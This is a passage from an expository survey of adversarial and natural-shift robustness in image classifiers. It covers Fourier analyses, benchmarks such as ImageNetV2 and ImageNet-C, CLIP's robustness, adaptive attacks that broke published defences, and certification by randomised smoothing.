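Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained why the same training helps with noise and hurts on fog. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness across the picture, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as differences between neighbouring pixels. If C(X) is the corrupted version of image X, and H is a filter that keeps only the fine detail, the high-frequency share of the corruption is

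‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖².

Noise has a large high-frequency component and many kinds of blur mainly alter fine detail, while fog and contrast changes are concentrated in the low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an l2 norm of 4. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with added noise greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. This suggests that both methods teach a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb.

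Yin and colleagues produced the same effect as adversarial training with a simpler method, training a network behind a filter that removed fine detail. The network's accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 74.5%, and its accuracy on fog fell from 90.0% to 81.9%. This training used no attacks, so the loss on fog does not depend on anything specific to adversarial training.

The explanation does not fully account for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy on the most severe fog was only 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network. They suggested that networks learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images consist mostly of low frequencies.

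The frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, so a filter that removes high-frequency noise would not reliably remove them. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found large differences between CIFAR-10 and sets derived from ImageNet. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), networks trained on CIFAR-10 are sensitive to perturbations at both low and high frequencies, while those trained on a reduced ImageNet are much more sensitive at low frequencies.

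More varied training avoided much of the trade-off. AutoAugment trains a network on a mixture of ordinary image edits that an algorithm has learned from data to improve accuracy on clean photographs. Yin and colleagues removed the edits that overlapped with the CIFAR-10-C benchmark, and the network still averaged 86% accuracy on it, compared with 77% for ordinary training and 81% for adversarial training. It beat the ordinarily trained network on every corruption but one.

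Whether adversarial training helped or hurt overall depended on the averaging method. It raised mean accuracy by about four points, but its mCE was 108, worse than the ordinary network's baseline of 100. The mCE compares error rates as ratios, so it heavily penalises a rise in error on fog from 10% to 27%.

### The size of the training perturbation

Results on full ImageNet were worse. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reported that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 29.1% of ImageNet-C images correctly, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one. Much of this gap reflects lower accuracy in general, because the adversarially trained network was also about 15 points worse on clean photographs. Fine-tuning on a well-chosen level of Gaussian noise worked better, raising accuracy from 42.3% to 47.1% even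 with the noise corruptions excluded, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced part of the disagreement to the perturbation limit used in training. Earlier researchers had tested networks trained for high robust accuracy, usually with an l∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Networks trained at that limit reached 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly less than the 74.5% reached with ordinary training. At a limit of 1/255, accuracy rose to 82.7%. The network that did best on corrupted images was therefore not the one that withstood the strongest attacks, and Kang and colleagues had found much the same for attacks held out of training.

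This is some of the better evidence for Goodfellow's hope that robustness inside the lp ball would extend beyond it. Kireev and colleagues also trained networks on l2 perturbations of at most 0.1, and these networks did better on corruptions about ten times that size. But on 100 ImageNet classes, the best lp training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%, while the stronger version of AugMix, which uses no attack, reached 59.3%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training still reduced accuracy on images corrupted by fog or contrast changes, even after Kireev and colleagues tuned the perturbation limit.

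## Tests on naturally changed images, 2020–2026

Another criticism of lp research is that most failures of deployed models come from ordinary changes in the data, and that robustness to lp-bounded perturbations does not reduce these failures. For example, a classifier's accuracy may fall when a clinic buys a different camera or shoppers photograph products in poor light, even though nobody is attacking it. Researchers call such a difference between training data and later data a natural distribution shift. ImageNet-C, the test that critics recommended in 2019, contained no new photographs.

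Benchmarks can test whether lp robustness helps with natural shift, though they can't establish how many failures in use are caused by attackers. Taori, Dave, Carlini and three colleagues (2020) ran a large-scale test in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers that other people had trained under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The collection included 78 networks with ordinary training, 86 with some robustness method such as adversarial training, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

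The natural tests used only unmodified images:

- **ImageNetV2** is a new set of photographs, whose collectors repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
- **ObjectNet** shows everyday objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-A** contains photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong.
- **ImageNet-R** contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 classes.
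- **ImageNet-Vid-Robust** and **YTBB-Robust** contain frames from videos.

People do about equally well on ImageNetV2 and the original ImageNet test set, so when a network does worse on ImageNetV2, wrong labels or unrecognizable pictures are unlikely to be the cause.

### Effective and relative robustness

A network can score higher on shifted images simply because it is a better classifier. Taori and colleagues illustrated this with two imaginary models. Model A gets 80% of standard test images and 75% of shifted ones right, while model B gets 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy falls by 14 points from the standard test, compared with 5 for model A.

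To separate robustness from general accuracy, they plotted the 78 ordinary networks and fitted a curve β, which gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a network with standard accuracy x:

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The logit transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. On this scale the ordinary networks fell almost exactly on a straight line for ImageNetV2. If acc₁ is a model's standard accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy on shifted images, its effective robustness is

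ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Suppose ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy usually score 70% on the shifted images, and those with 90% usually score 80%. Model A's effective robustness is then +5 points, and model B's is −4 points.

A method could raise ρ and still be useless, if it lowered standard accuracy a great deal and shifted accuracy a little less. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness. For a network f′ made by applying a robustness method to an ordinary network f,

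τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A useful method should make both numbers positive.

Not all papers use these definitions. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" to mean shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy, which would be 0.94 for model A and 0.84 for model B. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

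### Results on new photographs

Most robustness methods did not improve effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l∞ limit of 4/255 averaged about 60% accuracy across four lp attacks, compared with about 20% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Yet their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was nearly identical, at 0.53 and 0.46 points.

Taori and colleagues measured the correlation between robustness to synthetic changes and effective robustness to natural ones across all the networks that weren't trained in the ordinary way. A correlation of 1 would mean that the synthetic test perfectly predicts the natural one, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it has no predictive value.

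| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to lp attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The attacks were mild, with l∞ limits of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and l2 limits of 0.1 and 0.5. They still separated adversarially trained networks from the rest, so their mildness does not explain the low correlations for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

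Training on a synthetic change might not improve robustness to natural changes, even if the two kinds of robustness were well correlated. Robustness to changes in brightness had a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but networks trained on brightness changes gained little on new photographs. A network trained on changes in colour saturation lost 1% accuracy when the saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12%. On video frames, they lost 18% and 19% respectively.

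Results on ImageNet-A differed because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, a selection procedure much like the test set attack of Gilmer and colleagues. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A, and robustness methods made little difference.

Only more varied training data helped on several natural tests, and it helped inconsistently. A network trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on new photographs, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, but a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23. At best, more varied data reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and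 on subsets with fewer classes. Training on these smaller sets lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, so the quantity of data alone could not explain the gains.

### Video frames and drawings

Adversarial training did help with one kind of natural change, the differences between neighbouring video frames. Taori and colleagues took a central frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that looked similar to human viewers, and counted a network as wrong if it misclassified any of them. This resembles the standard rules but replaces the norm ball with real frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Robustness to lp attacks correlated strongly with effective robustness on these tests, at 0.84 and 0.70 respectively.

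The gain rarely made these networks the better choice. Among versions of ResNet-50, which could be compared directly with the undefended network, average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The adversarially trained networks handled neighbouring frames better than other networks of equally low accuracy, but they had lost so much general accuracy that the ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more of the videos correctly. Goodfellow's hope that robustness would extend beyond the norm ball therefore holds for similar frames, but with a loss of accuracy that most users would not want to accept.

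On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network came out ahead on both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. It also contained extra layers that remove noise from its internal signals, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain. The most accurate network on ImageNet-R without extra data, at 57.8%, used AdvProp, which also trains on adversarial examples. Taori and colleagues left the reason open. One plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely more on broad patterns, as Yin and colleagues had found, and a drawing of a dog keeps the dog's outline but loses the fine texture of its fur.

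These results contradict the claim that lp robustness never helps with natural change. They support a weaker version of the critique, because lp robustness did not help on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the tests most like a user taking new photographs.

Taori and colleagues wrote that they did not intend their results as a reason to stop studying adversarial examples. They called these "a genuine security problem" that is of interest regardless of any link to natural shift. They also warned that their tests covered only a few of the possible shifts and left out differences between demographic groups.

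### Whether corruptions can stand in for new photographs

Collecting and labelling new photographs is expensive, so researchers kept looking for synthetic tests that would predict results on natural ones. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argued that the choice of corruptions affected how well such tests worked. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, such as blurs, colour changes and spatial changes, so that training on one corruption tended to help with others in its group. They then compared 21 networks' results on thousands of random benchmarks with their results on natural tests. When benchmarks included three corruptions from every group, the average correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80 on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. Benchmarks of the same size drawn from fewer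 groups had lower correlations.

This only partly answers Taori and colleagues, because the two teams used different measures. Laugros and colleagues measured the plain loss of accuracy under shift, without correcting for what standard accuracy would predict. They considered their networks comparable in standard accuracy, but these ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger network with extra pre-training, so general quality may explain part of the correlation. They also excluded adversarial attacks, so their result is not evidence that lp robustness predicts robustness to these shifts.

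Synthetic corruptions can also help a tester find the images a classifier will fail on. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used photographs that had been displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again under many camera and lighting conditions. For each original that a classifier got right, they averaged the classifier's probability for the correct class over a set of corrupted copies, then ranked the originals by that average. Across 44 classifiers, testing the fifth with the lowest averages found 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would find about 20%. Synthetic corruptions therefore help predict failures under physical changes, though the classifier's confidence on the clean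 image already provides much of the same information.

### CLIP and varied training data

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP achieved a much larger improvement on natural shifts without using any robustness method. CLIP learned to match about 400 million images from the internet with their captions. It can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without training on the classes in question, by checking which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a banana", fits the image best. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts.

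They then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using the ImageNet training set. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted images fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which most resembles ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

CLIP's robustness most likely came from training images that were much more varied than ImageNet's; its captions were not the main cause. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP-style models and ordinary classifiers on the same captioned ImageNet pictures. Both followed roughly the same trend under natural shift, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's model.

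Varied data helps mainly with the kinds of images it contains. CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier on raw pixels, and Radford and colleagues found almost no images like MNIST in its training data. A test set may also overlap with the training data. Radford and colleagues detected a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 datasets and found that it seldom changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) also removed test images that were merely similar to training images. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 then fell, so overlap with or similarity to the training data may explain some of CLIP's advantage. They could examine only a subset of the training data because OpenAI had not released it all.

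There was also a dispute over the baseline. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, pointed out that ImageNet accuracy underrates a model that learned from other pictures. The curve β then predicts too little for the shifted images, and the model looks robust. When they used photographs from CLIP-style models' own training source as the standard test, the ImageNet classifiers looked more robust instead. Their solution was to predict shifted accuracy from both standard accuracies, x and y:

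logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

With this correction, the average effective robustness of models trained on 15 million captioned images from LAION, a public web collection, fell from 5.96 points to zero. For models trained on photographs from Flickr, it fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) kept ImageNet as the starting point and still rated most zero-shot CLIP models far more robust than ordinary classifiers.

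The two findings are compatible. Shi and colleagues explained where CLIP's advantage comes from, and someone who needs to classify drawings benefits from it under either formula. But their correction makes it harder to attribute CLIP's results to a general resistance to changes in images rather than to training on more kinds of pictures.

### Pre-training and lp attacks

If robustness to natural changes and robustness to lp perturbations had the same cause, CLIP should also have withstood small perturbations better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with ImageNet classifiers of the same design. The table gives percentage accuracy for two designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a newer type of network. The white-box attack takes repeated gradient steps, and the black-box attack estimates the gradient from queries. Both attacks limit the perturbation to an l∞ norm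 of 8/255.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 62.7 | 35.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9 | 52.6 | 60.5 | 22.8 | 0 | 30.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary | 84.2 | 74.1 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 0.7 | 75.5 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9 | 62.5 | 77.8 | 49.4 | 0 | 42.8 |

CLIP gained about 25 points on ImageNet-R with both network architectures. It gained on ImageNet-A only with ResNet-50, the network that was used to select that dataset's images, so the gain is partly a product of the selection. CLIP and ordinary training both failed almost completely under white-box attack. CLIP did worse under black-box attack, partly because it started with lower accuracy and partly because it lost more. The CLIP ResNet-50 lost 29 points, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 18.

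Smaller changes were also enough to fool CLIP. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation needed a median l∞ change of 0.0020 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.0002 for the CLIP version. The second figure is about a twentieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. A normal image file can't store a change that small, so the figure describes the model as a mathematical function better than it describes an image an attacker could send.

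Training on captions created another weakness. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet picture. The ordinary ResNet-50 still got 68.7% right, but the CLIP version got 22.6% right and chose the written class on 40% of the pictures. This attack needs no gradients and leaves the object recognisable, so it is closer to the content-preserving attacks of Gilmer and colleagues than to small lp-norm perturbations.

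Later evaluations confirm that pre-training alone does not provide lp robustness. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), unmodified CLIP averaged 64.9% on clean images from 15 datasets, but its accuracy under attack was below 10% on most of them and often close to zero. Adversarial training still helps. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), CLIP averaged 38.4% under attack after further training on attacked web images and their captions, with an l∞ limit of 1/255, an eighth of the limit in the table above. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that adversarially trained CLIP models did much better under attack but, as in earlier work, lost some accuracy on clean images.

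Larger training sets did not remove sensitivity to everyday edits either. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits reduced the accuracy of applications built on them.

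Robustness to natural changes and robustness to lp perturbations can therefore each improve without the other. Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack but did little for accuracy on new photographs, while varied pre-training did the reverse. This is strong evidence against using robust accuracy as a general measure of reliability on image data. Likewise, a developer who has solved natural shift by collecting more data has no reason to expect protection from an attacker.

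### Consistency of current models

In late 2026 the leading general-purpose models, which accept text and images, still made occasional mistakes on easy questions with no attacker involved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often, using 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture are not steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants.

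The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When allowed four tries, all five got at least one right answer in every family, so they could do each kind of task but did not always do so.

Scattered errors would explain much of this gap. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure still matters to anyone who relies on a model for a task that has many steps or in which a single error has serious consequences.

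The results do not give an error rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions where a failure would look absurd and kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. ImageNet-A was built with a similar selection. The findings show that capable models can fail without an attacker, as the natural-shift critique holds, but the study did not test whether training on small perturbations would reduce such failures. Visual perception remained the main difficulty, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less on images than on text.

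## The defence of small perturbations as a testbed for worst-case reliability

Robust accuracy predicts little about how a network will handle new photographs, but the researchers who developed the field's main methods seldom claimed it would. Mądry and colleagues presented resistance to a precisely defined class of attacks as "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models", and left better measures of visual similarity to later work. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues stated this position most fully, giving three reasons for studying attacks on models.

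Besides security, one reason to study small perturbations was that attacks can reveal failures too rare for ordinary testing. Suppose a system fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, and a tester would need about three billion for a 95% chance. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it far sooner. Carlini and colleagues argued that if a strong attacker cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not do so either.

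Their remaining reason was to measure progress towards human abilities. By 2019 the gap between people and machines was small on many standard tasks. Yet an attacker could often make a model that outperformed people do no better than random guessing. Robustness therefore measured a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy did not.

### What the norm ball provides

A claim about worst cases is hard to test, because a single counterexample refutes it and a failed search for one proves little. Restricting perturbations to a small norm ball makes such a claim testable. Every input in the ball keeps the original input's correct label, so no human has to judge it. The size limit also leaves no room for disagreement about whether an attack was allowed. Because the loss has a gradient, a program can search the ball for errors.

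Carlini and colleagues stressed that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. The claim that a classifier withstands every l∞ change of up to 8/255 on 46% of CIFAR-10 test images meets this standard, because anyone with the network's weights can try to refute it. The claim that a classifier "is robust" is too vague to falsify, since its designers can dismiss any failure as outside what they meant. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in a public challenge.

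These advantages explain why researchers chose the problem, but we need a further argument for why a result inside the ball should matter outside it.

### The necessary-condition argument

Carlini and colleagues had defended the standard rules by arguing that failure in the ball implies failure under more realistic threats. That argument can be made exact. Let B(x) be the norm ball around a test image x with label y, and let C(x) be the set of all content-preserving changes to x, of any size. For either set S, let A(S) be the share of test images for which the classifier f gives the right answer everywhere in the set:

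A(S) = share of test images x with f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

If B(x) lies inside C(x) for every test image, then any error in the ball is also an error in the larger set, and so

A(C) ≤ A(B).

Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on reliability over the larger set. If a network is right throughout the ball for 75% of images, it can be right throughout C for at most 75%. The bound doesn't depend on an exact definition of C, which nobody has. An attack that misses some errors overestimates A(B), so its estimate is still an upper bound on A(C), though a looser one.

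The argument assumes that every image in the ball keeps its original content. A limit of 0.4 had proved too large for MNIST. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, which had seemed safe, also lets some images lose their content. The team attacked all 10,000 test images against their best network, which misclassified 2,629. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the misclassified images. By the team's rule, 727 no longer fitted their original label. Some showed nothing clear, and in 39% of the 727, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label as the network. About 7% of the attacked test images therefore break the assumption. This is a rough estimate from very few raters, but it means that even a perfect classifier would score below 100%.

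For security, the larger set that matters is the inputs a particular attacker can deliver, and it may not contain the whole ball. The ballot experiments showed that an attacker who has to print a pattern and have a machine scan it cannot deliver every perturbation in the ball. A model's failure somewhere in the ball therefore does not prove that this attacker can make it fail.

Even when its assumption holds, the inequality gives only an upper bound on reliability, so raising that bound may not improve reliability at all. Training against perturbations in the ball can even create new errors elsewhere in C, as it did for shifted digits and foggy photographs.

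The argument also doesn't show that a deployed system needs this robustness to be secure enough. A system must be correct throughout the ball to be correct on *every* input in C, but the operator of a spam filter only wants to keep losses to actual spammers low. If those spammers never use small perturbations, a filter that fails in the ball may still achieve that. The argument is therefore much stronger for worst-case reliability, where the stated goal is to have no errors, than for everyday security.

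Even if robustness to small perturbations is necessary for worst-case reliability, it could still be a poor problem to work on if researchers learned nothing else from solving it. The case for the testbed therefore also depends on what they have learned from it about how to test networks, how to prove things about them and what they represent.

### Broken defences and adaptive attacks

The clearest lessons came from defences that failed. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical proof.

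Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking. The models still made errors on inputs inside the perturbation ball, but standard attacks had no useful gradient to follow to find them. Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of obfuscated gradients and a way around each.

| What spoiled the gradient | How the new attack recovered it |
|---|---|
| A step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image | Run the filter as usual, but treat it as if it changed nothing when calculating the gradient |
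| Randomness in the network or in its treatment of the image | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long loop of repeated calculation, which makes the gradient vanish or explode | Search over a different variable, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged |

The first remedy works because a cleaning filter g is meant to leave an image almost unchanged. If g(x) ≈ x, its derivative is close to 1, and the network's gradient at the cleaned image is a good enough guide.

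With these methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, staying within the limits each defence's designers had set. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, close to the original result.

They also listed warning signs of a flawed evaluation. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats one with many steps, or if a black-box attack beats a white-box attack that has strictly more information. The evaluation is also flawed if an attack with no limit on perturbation size fails on some images, since the attacker could replace the image with another.

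Researchers took much of this advice. In 2017 almost no defence papers tested their defence against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to break that specific defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether the better tests had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover different ideas, without knowing beforehand which would fail, and circumvented all of them.

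The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs survive, so the loss forms plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. The defence's designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better. It failed here because k-Winners-Take-All prevented the attack used in training from finding the errors that the network needed to learn from.

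Another defence was designed to detect attacks by adding random noise to an image and checking whether the network's raw scores shifted more than they would for an ordinary image. Standard attacks failed this check because they produce images that are either classified with suspiciously high confidence or so close to the boundary that a little noise changes the classification. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the input until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. After they added averaging over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacks, whereas its designers had reported catching 71.4%.

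A third defence made errors at random. On MNIST, it misclassified the same unaltered digit about 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the digit repeatedly.

The original tests had usually failed because researchers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to build their stronger attacks. They informed the designers of all thirteen defences. One team did not reply, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

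This history is good evidence for the testbed. The designers had stated exact limits, so other researchers could prove them wrong within those limits, and do so again when the methods improved. Goodfellow argued that even a broken defence is often useful, because it leads someone to develop a stronger attack. But the main lesson was not new to security engineers. Carlini and colleagues traced it to Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883, which says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The norm ball gave machine-learning researchers many clear cases in which ignoring this principle produced false results.

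Researchers have since standardised their tests. AutoAttack runs four different attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent, and one uses no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack's popularity as a response to Carlini and colleagues' checklist. A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable but cannot replace adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate these, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

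Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, object to equating robustness with accuracy under any one attack. Their alternative measure compares where an image has edges with where the network is most sensitive to change, and it requires neither a norm nor a limit on perturbation size. It ranked about 84% of pairs of models in the same order as attack-based tests did. But they judged the measure against those tests, so it does not yet offer independent evidence about robustness outside the lp ball.

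### Randomised smoothing

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation within a given distance can change the network's answer. In 2019, exact certification methods could handle only networks of moderate size, and the faster approximate methods could not handle ImageNet either. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that doesn't require analysing the network.

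They start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. If ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value, then

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + ε) = c.

Suppose f gives the winning class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer stays the same for every change with an l2 size below

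R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the same normal distribution function as in the half-space formula of Ford and colleagues. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ = 0.5 and the classifier assigns 99% of the noisy copies to the same class, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at 90% and rises to 1.55 at 99.9%.

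The proof looks for the worst base classifier consistent with the vote. An attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all classifiers that give class A to a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its share of votes for A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This probability is above one half, and A still wins the vote, exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other base classifier does at least as well. Ford and colleagues used the half-space formula to locate errors, and Cohen and colleagues turned it into a guarantee by taking a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

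Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, calculate a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If that value is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The chance of an invalid certificate is then at most 0.1% per image. The program requires no assumptions about f, so it works with networks of any size. The program certified correct answers on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier, as follows.

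| l2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of unaltered images correctly, so the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. The certified changes are also very small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change of l2 size 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by about a third of one brightness step. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. At that speed, the 50,000 images in the validation set would take about 64 days. Cohen and colleagues certified 500. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies.

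Adding votes cannot produce a large radius either. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the program can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, because it cannot rule out rare errors that did not appear in the sample. Raising σ increases this limit but hides more of the picture under noise.

This answers the problem of broken defences, since no later attack can overturn a valid proof. But the proof covers only the ball. Cohen and colleagues showed that, if we know nothing about f except the vote, the changes we can certify form exactly an l2 ball. Its shape comes from the Gaussian noise and is unrelated to what people notice or what attackers want. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" against certified defences. Such an attack must work outside the certified region, so the choice of region matters as much as the proof. According to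 *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers later used other kinds of noise to certify other shapes and added adversarial training to obtain larger l2 radii, while other work produced negative results about the method.

The lesson about guarantees is therefore partly general. Voting over a component's outputs on randomly changed copies of an input can give an unreliable component a provable property, whatever its design. But someone has to specify the set of changes mathematically, and nobody can do that for the set of all clear pictures of a bird.

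### Robust networks and human vision

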